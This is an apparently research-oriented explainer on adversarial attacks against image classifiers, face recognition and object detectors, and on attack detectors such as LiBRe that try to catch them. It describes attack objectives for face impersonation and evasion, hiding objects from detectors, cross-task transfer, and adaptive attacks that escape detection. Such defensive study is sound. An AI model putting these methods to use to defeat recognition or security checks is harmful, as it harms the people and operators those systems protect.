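# Detecting Adversarial Images Across Vision Tasks: Classification, Face Recognition and Object Detection

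## What is an attack detector, and what would it mean for one to work across tasks?

An image classifier labels what a picture shows, a face verification system determines whether two photographs show the same person, and an object detector draws boxes around the objects in a scene and gives each a class label and a confidence score. All three usually run on neural networks, and an attacker can make any of them give a wrong output by deliberately altering the input. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example.

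Some defences train networks to resist adversarial images. Others leave the network unchanged and add an attack detector, a separate component that decides whether an incoming image is adversarial. The full name distinguishes it from an object detector. The network it protects is called the protected model. When the attack detector flags an image, the system can reject it. The system can also ask a human to check the image, as *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests for face recognition.

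Research on attack detectors has concentrated on classifiers. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the field for image classification only. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) compared ten earlier surveys of defences in general, and only one covered object detection. This gap may matter because, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026), detection methods first proposed for object recognition often fail on networks that extract features, such as those used for face verification.

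### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise to a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both pictures. Its confidence was also much higher for the wrong label than for the right one, which matters for some attack detectors discussed below.

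Formally, given a model f and an image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ where f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the distance between x and x′ stays within a limit ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget. The budget usually caps the change to any single pixel value. In an 8-bit colour image, each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most 4 steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124, a shift of under 2% of the range. At 16/255, the same value can end up anywhere from 104 to 136, a shift of about 6%, which can start to show on a plain background.

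Papers write budgets in different ways. Metzen and colleagues used the 0–255 scale, so their ε of 4 is 4/255 in papers that use a 0–1 scale. They also ran attacks that cap the overall (Euclidean) length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, with limits of 20 to 80 on the small CIFAR-10 images and 400 to 1,200 on larger ones. These limits don't convert simply into a per-pixel budget.

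Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit in the network computes w·x, where x is the input and w is the unit's list of weights. If the attacker shifts every input value by ε in the direction of the corresponding weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A 200 by 200 colour image has 120,000 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 4/255, the sum grows by almost 19, although no single value changes visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because it is not aligned with the weights. This explanation may be incomplete. Metzen and colleagues relay Tanay and Griffin's objection that the ordinary signal w·x also grows with the size of the image.

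### Gradient attacks, generated images and patches

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from the panda paper, computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the error. It then moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the error, in one step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the original image and J is the error.

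Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the attack replaces it with the nearest permitted image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from a large number of random points and reached similar error values each time. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

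Generative attacks produce the altered picture with an image generator, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model, so their noise looks different from that of gradient attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this noise as strong in salient and finely detailed regions and weak in the background. They report that attack detectors that do well on gradient attacks perform poorly on it. Some generative attacks specifically target faces, for instance by adding adversarial make-up.

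An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern, often printable, whose pixels the attacker optimises to mislead a model. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, which the classifier VGG16 identified as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the same network classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker could use it without knowing the scene. The attacker can change pixels inside a patch by almost any amount, so a patch is limited by its area rather than by a per-pixel budget such as 4/255.

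A definition based on ε therefore excludes patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a definition that takes a human as the reference. The model's answer must change, the human's must not, and the human must perceive the two images as close. The sticker easily meets the first two conditions, since the model reports a toaster and a person looking at the table would not. The third is debatable because the sticker is garish.

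### A score, a threshold and AUROC

An attack detector typically scores each image on how likely it is to be adversarial and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Two rates measure its performance. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial images that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that do.

The first of these depends on what counts as adversarial. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only effective attacks, meaning attacked images that fooled the protected model. Studies that also count failed attacks measure a different quantity. Excluding failed attacks is sensible because an attacker who cared only about escaping detection could leave the image untouched and succeed every time.

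Take three clean images with scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three adversarial images with scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. No threshold separates them perfectly:

| Threshold | Adversarial images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.15 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

To compare attack detectors without picking a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the curve traced by these pairs of rates as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so it can be worked out by counting pairs. There are nine pairs here. The adversarial image at 0.3 beats the clean images at 0.1 and 0.2 but loses to the one at 0.4. The images at 0.5 and 0.9 beat all three. That makes 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 correctly ordered pairs out of 9, an AUROC of 0.89.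 (A tie would count as half.)

An AUROC of 1 means that every adversarial image scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector is worse than chance because clean images tend to score higher than adversarial ones. A high AUROC does not guarantee high accuracy at a given threshold. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an attack detector with an AUROC of 0.877 but an accuracy of only 0.708 at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

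### What the attack detector reads

Aldahdooh and colleagues classify attack detectors first by whether the designer used adversarial examples in training, while *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) distinguishes input transformations, feature statistics, model behaviour and consistency checks. For moving between tasks, it is more useful to classify detectors by the information they take in, because a new task may change or remove that information.

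Some attack detectors use only the image. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers: 9 describe its frequency spectrum, 39 the strength and direction of its local brightness changes, 2 its edges and texture, and 1 its distance from a reference set of normal images. A small conventional classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. Once trained, the detector needs nothing from the protected model, which could be replaced without affecting the detector's output. Training still depends on a network, though, because the adversarial images in the training set have to come from attacks on one.

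Other detectors use the protected model's internal features, which are the intermediate values its layers compute. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to a middle layer of a classifier and trained it to output the probability that the input was adversarial. Other methods in this group measure how far an image's features lie from those typical of its predicted class. All of them need access to these features, which a company renting a face recognition service may well not have. Each detector is also specific to one network, because a replacement may have layers of different sizes, and even layers of the same size will not encode the same things.

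The remaining group of detectors examines outputs. The version that needs the least computation flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that an attack can still produce a confident wrong prediction. In the panda example, a confidence check would have trusted the incorrect gibbon label at 99.3% more than the correct panda label at 57.7%.

Disagreement between predictions is a more promising output signal. Feature squeezing, for example, blurs the image or reduces its colour depth, runs the protected model again and compares the two predictions, on the theory that adversarial noise is fragile. Other methods compare the model's prediction with a second model's or, as in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), compare predictions across different tasks. These methods use only model outputs, but they require extra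 runs or extra models. They also need those outputs to be in a suitable form, and a face verification network that returns a similarity score has no class confidence to inspect.

The borders are blurred. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general text descriptions in a model that links images and language. Those similarity scores are outputs in a sense, but the model doesn't use them to pick a class.

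In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, three detectors independent of the protected model scored AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on an attack absent from training, against 0.87 and 0.91 for two methods tied to the model. This doesn't establish that independence is better in general, because the result covers one gradient attack on one dataset and the developers of the top-scoring method compiled the table. One of the three independent detectors also took almost 400 seconds to process 100 images, while the others took under five.

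### Method transfer, detector transfer and unseen attacks

The claim "it works for faces too" can refer to method transfer or detector transfer. In method transfer, the same detection method works on a new task after someone refits or retrains it for that task. In detector transfer, an already trained attack detector works on a new task, network or kind of image without retraining. Detector transfer is a much stronger claim: it would save the operator from collecting data and generating attacks for each system, whereas method transfer saves a research team from inventing a new method. The warning in the face verification survey that methods from object recognition often fail could apply to either.

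Detector transfer and method transfer can differ widely in performance even when the task stays fixed. In the GraphRectify experiments, Vashagh and Razavi-Far built an attack detector on the internal features of one image classifier and then replaced the classifier with another. Reusing the attack detector without adaptation (detector transfer) gave an average AUROC of 0.299, while training the same design from scratch on the new classifier (method transfer) gave 0.840. Their own technique is partway between the two approaches, since it keeps the trained core and retrains only the part that translates the new classifier's features. It reached 0.877.

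An operator would probably see an AUROC higher than 0.299, because the unadapted version had to use random connections where layer sizes did not match. The attacks in these tests were also designed to lower the attack detector's score, which alone can push an AUROC below 0.5.

Generalisation to unseen attacks is a separate matter, in which the task and the protected model stay the same and only the attack type is new. An attack detector often generalises better from one attack to another than in the reverse direction. Metzen and colleagues trained an attack detector on FGSM, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 89% on FGSM to 61% on one version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label. An attack detector trained on that version of DeepFool was 84% accurate on FGSM.

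An attack detector that works on unseen attacks may still fail when the attack targets a new network. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests the two separately, training on attacks against the classifier ResNet18 in both cases. One of its baselines caught 85% of adversarial images from an unseen attack on ResNet18, but only 10% when the same attack targeted a different network. The paper's own method went from 98% to 93%, so a large drop is avoidable, but a paper that reports only unseen attacks has not shown that its detector works on other networks.

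### What the attacker knows

Each of these results also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know about two separate things, the first of which is the protected model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, which FGSM and PGD need. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the training data but not the architecture, so they build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the protected model.

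An attacker may be unaware of the attack detector, know roughly what type it is, or have full access to it. This knowledge is independent of what the attacker knows about the classifier, so "white-box" in a paper often means that the attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know the attack detector exists. Metzen and colleagues argue that access to both is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier alone, because users often see a classifier's predictions, while the attack detector's verdict can stay inside the system.

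An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the attack detector, to mislead the protected model and escape detection. Metzen and colleagues built one that follows a weighted combination of two gradients, one that raises the classifier's error and one that lowers the attack detector's alarm score. When the weight σ was 0.3 or 0.4, the accuracy of their ordinary attack detector fell almost to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Retraining the attack detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70% for every σ they tried.

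## What changes when the output is a face match or a set of boxes instead of a label?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It outputs a probability for each one, and the label with the highest probability is its answer. Let y be the correct label and J the classification loss, the error that FGSM and PGD raise. The attacker's objective is then:

maximise J(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

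The term ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so the condition is the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, which is harder, as Kilany and Mahfouz note in their survey of face verification. In both cases, the attacker changes one image to change one label, and it is easy to tell whether the attack worked.

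### From a list of people to a similarity score

Face recognition can also be done as closed-set classification, where the right answer is always on a fixed list of labels. A system for an office with 500 employees could treat each employee as a label and return 500 probabilities. Adding another employee would mean retraining at least the last layer of the network.

Most face recognition systems compare faces instead of assigning labels, as Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*. The network turns each photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the face, and the system compares vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Such a system is open-set, meaning it can handle people who were not in the training data.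 To enrol someone new, the operator only has to store a vector.

Face verification (1:1) compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Face identification (1:N) compares one photograph with those of N enrolled people and looks for the closest match. The US standards institute NIST (2019) measures verification by the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate, the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), identification error rates also depend on the number of people enrolled.

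The chance of a false match rises quickly with the number of people enrolled. Suppose a threshold wrongly matches 1% of pairs of different people. If the comparisons were independent, a search against 100 enrolled strangers would produce at least one false match 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The operator of a 1:N system therefore needs a stricter threshold, and an altered photograph that passes a 1:1 check might not match anyone in a 1:N search. NIST treats "investigation" as a separate case, in which the threshold is zero and the system returns its best candidates, however weak. An attacker hiding from such a search has to stay off the candidate list.

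### Copying another image's features

When the output is a similarity score, there is no label for the attacker to change. A deep-feature attack works on the feature vector directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced it using ordinary photographs and image classifiers. Let g be a second picture, called the guide image, and φ(x) the features of image x at some chosen layer. The objective is:

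minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The altered image still looks like the original x to a person, but its features resemble those of the guide image g. In a test with 100 random pairs of images and a budget of 10/255, the classifier never gave the altered image its original label. It gave the guide's label in 95% of cases, even though the objective doesn't use labels.

Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the altered images' features looked unnatural. They fitted a statistical model to the features of the guide's neighbours, and the altered images fitted it well, which is a problem for attack detectors that search for outlying features. However, the altered image often lay much closer to the guide than other images of that class lay to their own nearest neighbours. An attack detector could treat an implausibly close match as suspicious, but an attacker who knew this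 could stop optimising a little earlier.

Massoli and colleagues brought the attack to face recognition and found it more effective against verification than attacks on a classification loss.

### Impersonation and evasion

In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to pass as a particular other person, so the guide is a photograph of that person. In an evasion attack, also called dodging or obfuscation, the attacker tries not to match their own photograph. The objective then changes sign, and the attacker maximises ‖φ(x′) − φ(r)‖², where r is another photograph of the same person. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this version for faces in *LiBRe*, a detection method tested on all three tasks. They took pairs of photographs of the same person and altered one to push its features away from the other's.

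An adversarial face image can impersonate another person without evading recognition as the original one. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tests an adversarial patch for impersonation, which succeeds if the cosine similarity to the target exceeds a threshold. On a ResNet50 network, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 66% to 77%. Average similarity to the original person was still 76%, so some of these images may well have matched both people.

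The paper's results also show how much an attack's success rate depends on the similarity scores before the attack. On another network, FaceNet, the patch raised similarity to the target much more than on ResNet50, from 18% to 48%. Yet the attack succeeded in only 27% of trials, compared with 54% on ResNet50. The likely reason is that ResNet50 gives almost everyone high similarity scores. Without any patch, average similarity to a random person was already 68%, so a small increase could be enough for the attack to succeed.

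A face-match threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and evasion look harder, because impersonation succeeds when the score is above the threshold and evasion succeeds when it is below. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, compared how success is measured for thirteen published methods of shielding one's own photographs from face recognition. Ten use the same four thresholds, which date from 2021. These thresholds should accept 1% of pairs of different people as matches, but they accept 2.3% to 5.4% when the networks receive whole photographs. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

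The preparation of the photograph also affects how often an attack succeeds. A deployed system finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops the picture before passing it to the network. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the same altered files with and without this alignment. Evasion with MI-FGSM, an iterative gradient attack with momentum, succeeded 54.8% of the time on whole photographs and 24.3% of the time after alignment. The success rate of their own attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

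In research on attack detectors, the set of effective attacks therefore depends on more than the images. Two studies could start with the same altered photographs, keep only those that fooled the protected model, and still end up with different test sets because one aligned the faces or used a stricter threshold.

### Boxes, overlap and duplicates

An object detector has a more complicated output. It generates many candidates for each image, as Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*. Each candidate has a box, a probability for every class, and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. Some designs have no separate objectness score and instead add a "background" class to the list of classes.

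The object detector then discards candidate boxes with low confidence. It removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next most confident box that remains.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the offset is 50 pixels, they share 5,000 and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. With a limit of 0.5, the object detector deletes the weaker box in the first case and keeps both in the second.

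Training an object detector means minimising a sum of losses, and the basic attack raises the same sum:

maximise L_cls(x′) + L_loc(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

L_cls is the classification loss over all objects, and L_loc is the localisation loss, which grows as the boxes move away from their correct positions. Chow and colleagues write objectness as a third term.

An attacker doesn't need to raise every term in the detector's loss. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang altered images to raise only the classification loss and found that the boxes became less accurate too. Raising only the localisation loss also made the labels worse. They suggest this happens because both tasks share most of the network and because duplicate removal uses class scores and box positions together. Only the shared network can explain this experiment, since they measured the outputs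 before duplicate removal. The tasks overlap only partly, though, as the pixel changes that hurt classification most differed from those that hurt localisation most.

### Hiding, appearing and mislabelling attacks

An attack that only raises an object detector's total loss has unpredictable effects. When Chow and colleagues ran one on four photographs, the detector reported false objects in three and nothing in the fourth, which showed two cats. Attackers who want a particular effect choose a loss that targets it.

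A hiding attack makes objects disappear from the output. The version by Chow and colleagues lowers the objectness loss computed as if the image were empty, which pushes every candidate's objectness towards zero. An appearing attack raises the same loss, which fills the output with false objects. A mislabelling attack keeps the boxes where they are and changes the classes. In one example, the detector labelled a stop sign as an umbrella but still correctly found a person in the same picture.

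With small pixel changes of about 8/255, the untargeted attack cut the mean average precision (mAP) of one YOLOv3 object detector from 83.4 to 0.6. mAP combines how many of the real objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, averaged over classes. A perfect score is 100.

Success rates are harder to interpret for an object detector than for a classifier. Chow and colleagues count hiding and mislabelling attacks per object but appearing attacks per image, where an attack succeeds if the number of boxes goes up. For a single image with ten objects, an attack that hides one object has a hiding success rate of 10%, while an attack that adds one false box has an appearing success rate of 100%. An attack that does both leaves the number of boxes unchanged, so it counts as a failed appearing attack even though the output now has two errors.

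An altered object that fools a classifier may not fool an object detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, discuss physical stop signs that an earlier team had altered to mislead a classifier. That team cropped the signs out of the video frames before classifying them. When the object detector Faster R-CNN processed full frames, it still found the signs reliably. Lu, Sibai and Fabry suspect that cropping poorly imitates how a detector picks its own boxes, and that the detector's internal resizing may disrupt the adversarial pattern.

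They then built an attack for object detectors by lowering the average "stop sign" score over many video frames. On a single image, tiny changes made Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign. A pattern that kept working as the camera approached had to be much more conspicuous. They printed three patterns and stuck them onto a real sign. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally, and the most extreme one was more effective.

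The same attack made a face detector (an object detector that looks only for faces) miss faces. This result also depends on the confidence threshold, which the researchers raised from 0.6 to 0.8 because the detector reported faces so readily. The higher threshold makes faces easier to hide, because the attack only has to push a face's score below 0.8 rather than 0.6.

Hiding attacks therefore also matter for face recognition, which starts with a face detector. If the detector finds no face, the system has nothing to compare. Parlayıcı and colleagues count this as a successful evasion, which makes sense for surveillance. If face recognition controls a door lock, the same attack would only keep the attacker out.

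### Which signals remain for an attack detector

Attack detectors that read class probabilities have no input to work with in open-set face recognition. The network may well have been trained with a final layer that had one output per training identity, but the people it later compares are not among those identities, so the system ignores or removes the layer. Massoli and colleagues had to train a new final layer for the 500 people in their dataset before they could run ordinary classification attacks on a face network.

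Keeping the classification layer from training wouldn't help much. For someone outside the training set, it would return probabilities of being various people in that set, and these could be low or spread out even for an unaltered photograph. Methods that compare an image's features with those typical of its predicted class have a similar problem, because there is no predicted class. In verification, they could use the reference photograph's features instead, but an impersonation attack has already moved the image's features towards those.

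The similarity score is a weak signal of whether a face image is adversarial. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) tests face images built to match a chosen person under strict thresholds. At a confidence threshold of 99, a baseline attack succeeded at most 0.60% of the time, but the paper's strongest version exceeded 92.80% at a high-security threshold. Some of its images scored higher than genuine pairs of photographs, although they didn't look like the target. An attack detector that treated high scores as evidence of a genuine match would have accepted these images, much as a confidence check would have accepted the panda image misclassified as a gibbon.

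A detector can still use the image and the network's internal features. Deng and colleagues chose features for this reason. Their method measures how much an image's features vary between several versions of the network's last layers, so it needs no class probabilities. Feature squeezing could in principle work too if it compared feature vectors instead of predictions, but it would need a new threshold for how far the vector may move.

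Object detectors output a set of class probabilities for each box. These probabilities can help reveal mislabelling, because the mislabelled box is still in the output, but they don't help when an attack successfully hides an object, because that object has no box in the final output. To catch a hiding attack, an attack detector would have to read the candidate boxes before the confidence threshold removes them, which requires access to the system's internals.

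Most attack detectors give one verdict per image, and Deng and colleagues keep this format for object detection. The format suits a classifier, because rejecting the image means rejecting one label. But in a street scene with a mislabelled stop sign and nine correctly detected cars, a single alarm covers all ten objects and doesn't show which one is wrong. A self-driving car can't simply discard the frame and ask a human, so it would be more useful if the attack detector reported that the sign is in doubt and the cars are fine.

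A single score may also miss local attacks. Chow and colleagues mention a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, which covers 0.9% of a 416 by 416 image. If the attack detector averages some property over the whole image, a patch that small may barely change the average.

### Attacks aimed at another model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knew which task to target. An altered image can also cause errors in models the attacker never used, which researchers call attack transfer (this is different from detector transfer). The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) separates transfer between architectures from transfer between tasks, such as from classification to object detection.

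In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of an attack that works across many tasks. The attack computes the feature map at a middle layer of a publicly available classifier, then changes the image to reduce the standard deviation of the values in that map. It does this without labels or a task-specific loss. The effect on the feature map is a bit like lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects fade. They reasoned that early layers extract similar features whatever the task, so making those features more uniform should deprive any vision model of information.

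They tested the attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, on four Google Cloud Vision services, using 100 images from each of three datasets. They treated the services' own answers on clean images as correct, so every score started at 100. Under attack, label accuracy fell to 23%, object detection mAP to 32.9, accuracy on explicit content to 35%, and the share of correctly recognised words to 4.1%. Ordinary attacks on a classification loss also transferred between tasks, but less strongly. MI-FGSM on the same source network lowered label accuracy to 41% and object detection mAP to 42.6.

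An attack on one object detector may not transfer to another. Chow and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with a budget half as large, then gave the altered images to SSD300, a detector built on the same type of base network. SSD300's mAP fell only from 76.1 to 75.8. There is also less research on transfer between detectors than between classifiers, according to *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026).

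Attackers may be able to target several tasks more directly in newer systems because those tasks depend on one model. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) develops attacks that work on CLIP, a model that links images and text, and on models built on CLIP for other tasks. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) provides a benchmark of 3,000 samples for models that each handle several tasks. In this benchmark, a single alteration has to change an object's identity in captions, object detection and two tasks concerning image regions.

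An attack detector may receive images that were altered using a model other than the one it protects. Lu and colleagues give the example of a website that checks every upload with both a text recogniser and a filter for explicit images. An attacker has to fool both, so the attack detector guarding one also receives the changes meant for the other. An attack detector may also face grey-box attacks, in which the attacker works on a substitute model. In both cases, the attacker used a different network and possibly a different objective, so the alteration may not resemble the attacks in the attack detector's training data.

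It isn't obvious how to score such images. A study that counts only effective attacks would exclude an altered image if the protected model's output stayed the same. The website's operator would probably still want it flagged, since it may have fooled the other filter.

| Task | Output | Unit of decision | Attack goal | Usable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One probability per label | One image | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Image, internal features, class probabilities, change in the prediction after blurring |
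| Face verification and identification | Similarity score, or a ranked list of enrolled people | One pair of photographs (1:1), or one search (1:N) | Impersonation or evasion | Image, internal features, reference photograph, change in the feature vector after blurring; no class probabilities in open-set systems |
| Object detection | Boxes with class probabilities and confidence scores | One object, with many per image | Hiding, appearing or mislabelling | Image or parts of it, internal features, class probabilities for each box, discarded candidates, relations between objects |

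## Can one detection method be fitted to all three tasks?

LiBRe (Lightweight Bayesian Refinement) is a 2021 method that Deng and colleagues tested on all three tasks. Few researchers had tried to detect attacks on object detectors by then. The paper is still useful because it shows which parts of a method can stay the same across the tasks and which have to change.

### Twenty copies of the last block

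A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, which amounts to a large set of networks that all fit the training data fairly well. These networks should mostly agree on images like the ones they learned from, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar image because nothing in training pushed them towards the same answer. Deng and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a kind of unfamiliar image and use the disagreement as the detection score.

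The most direct way to get such a set is to train many networks separately, but 20 networks take about 20 times as much computation to train and run. LiBRe starts from one already trained network and makes 20 copies of its last block of feature layers. It keeps a single copy of the earlier layers and the final output layer. In the classifier ResNet-50, it copies the last residual block, a small group of layers with a shortcut around them.

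The 20 copies are identical at first, so they produce the same outputs. Fine-tuning on the task's ordinary training data makes them differ. For each training image, the procedure picks one copy at random, computes the usual task loss with it, and updates that copy and the shared layers. Each copy therefore learns from a different selection of images.

LiBRe depends heavily on making this random choice separately for each image. When Deng and colleagues picked one copy for a whole batch instead, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.433 on FGSM and from 0.994 to 0.887 on PGD. They attribute the drops to the shared layers, which train poorly when the gradient varies widely with each choice of copy.

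Fine-tuning also rewards the copies for disagreeing about altered images. The procedure adds random noise to a training image, passes the noisy image through two randomly chosen copies, a and b, and adds this term to the quantity that training maximises:

α · min(‖z_a − z_b‖², γ)

The vectors z_a and z_b are the features from the two copies. Maximising the term pushes them apart until their squared distance reaches the cap γ, beyond which the term stops increasing. The weight α sets how much the term counts relative to the ordinary task loss.

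The noise takes little compute to produce because it doesn't require running an attack. Deng and colleagues argue that it covers all kinds of adversarial examples, since random noise could produce any change within the budget. This argument is weak because random noise will practically never line up with the gradient as FGSM's changes do.

The experimental evidence for the noise is much better. One of the paper's baselines, LMFVI, is a simpler Bayesian method that also changes only the last few layers. Its AUROC on FGSM was 0.029 without the noise term and 0.990 with it. The AUROC of MFVI, which makes the whole network Bayesian, rose from 0.102 to 0.986. The noise may well contribute more to LiBRe's performance than the 20 copies do, but the paper has no test of LiBRe without the noise.

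After fine-tuning, each image passes through the shared layers once and then through all 20 copies. The average over the copies gives the normal output, and the variance gives the detection score. In the timing test by Deng and colleagues, a batch of 32 ImageNet images took just over 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.035 for the original network. The two Bayesian baselines that had to rerun the whole network took 0.8 and 2.1 seconds.

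### How to calculate the variance

Let z₁ to z_T be the feature vectors that T copies produce for an image x, and let z̄ be their average. The detection score is:

U(x) = [‖z₁‖² + … + ‖z_T‖² − T·‖z̄‖²] / (T − 1)

This is the usual sample variance, summed over all the features. It equals half the average squared distance between two copies' vectors, so it grows as the vectors spread apart.

Suppose there are three copies and each produces only two features:

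| | Copies agree | Copies scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Copy 2 | (3.1, 4) | (5, 2) |
| Copy 3 | (2.9, 4) | (1, 6) |
| Average | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Sum of squared lengths | 75.02 | 91 |
| Score U | 0.01 | 8 |

The average vector (3, 4) has a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25, so T·‖z̄‖² is 75 in both columns. The score U is (75.02 − 75)/2 = 0.01 when the copies agree and (91 − 75)/2 = 8 when they scatter. For faces and object detection, LiBRe averages the features before the system makes its decision, so the system would give the same answer in both columns and only U would differ.

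The score also depends on the scale of the features. If a network's features were all ten times as large, U would be 100 times as large, even though the relative differences between the copies would be unchanged. An alarm threshold chosen for one network is therefore unlikely to suit another.

### Results on the three tasks

All attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the iterative ones took 20 steps of 1/255. Besides FGSM and PGD, the attacks included BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point, C&W, which lowers the correct label's score until another label scores higher, and DIM, which randomly transforms the image at each step so that the attack works on more networks. The object detection dataset was COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

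| Task | Protected model | Attacks | LiBRe's AUROC | Effect of fine-tuning on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | ResNet-50 | 10 | 0.983 to 1.000 | Accuracy 76.13% before, 76.19% after |
| Open-set face recognition | IResNet-50, trained with three different losses | 9 | 0.998 to 1.000 | Accuracy changed by at most 0.34 percentage points on any test set |
| COCO object detection | YOLOv5-s | 4 | 0.936 to 0.972 | mAP@.5 0.559 before, 0.545 after |

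On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues compared LiBRe with two older attack detectors that also use a network's features, kernel density (KD) and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They trained KD and LID separately for each attack and tested them on that same attack, which should favour them. They did not train LiBRe on any attacks. KD and LID did slightly better on some attacks, such as BIM, where they scored 1.000 and 0.999 against LiBRe's 0.984. However, KD scored 0.624 on its worst attack and LID scored 0.762 on its worst, while LiBRe never scored below 0.983.

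LiBRe also did well on attacks made with a different network. Deng and colleagues computed adversarial images on ResNet-152 and gave them to the protected ResNet-50, and LiBRe scored between 0.982 and 1.000. The paper calls this "model transfer", although only the attack was transferred between networks. On SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, LiBRe scored 0.969.

The face recognition results are the highest of the three tasks. They cover nine attacks on three networks, with each score averaged over several sets of face pairs. The C&W attack is missing because it needs class scores. MC dropout, a baseline that switches off random units and measures how much the features vary, scored between 0.660 and 1.000. The comparison is not quite even because memory limits forced the researchers to attack the MC dropout network with dropout switched off.

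All the face attacks were evasion attacks. Impersonation could be harder for LiBRe to detect, because the altered image's features resemble those of a real face, and the 20 copies may differ little in the features they compute.

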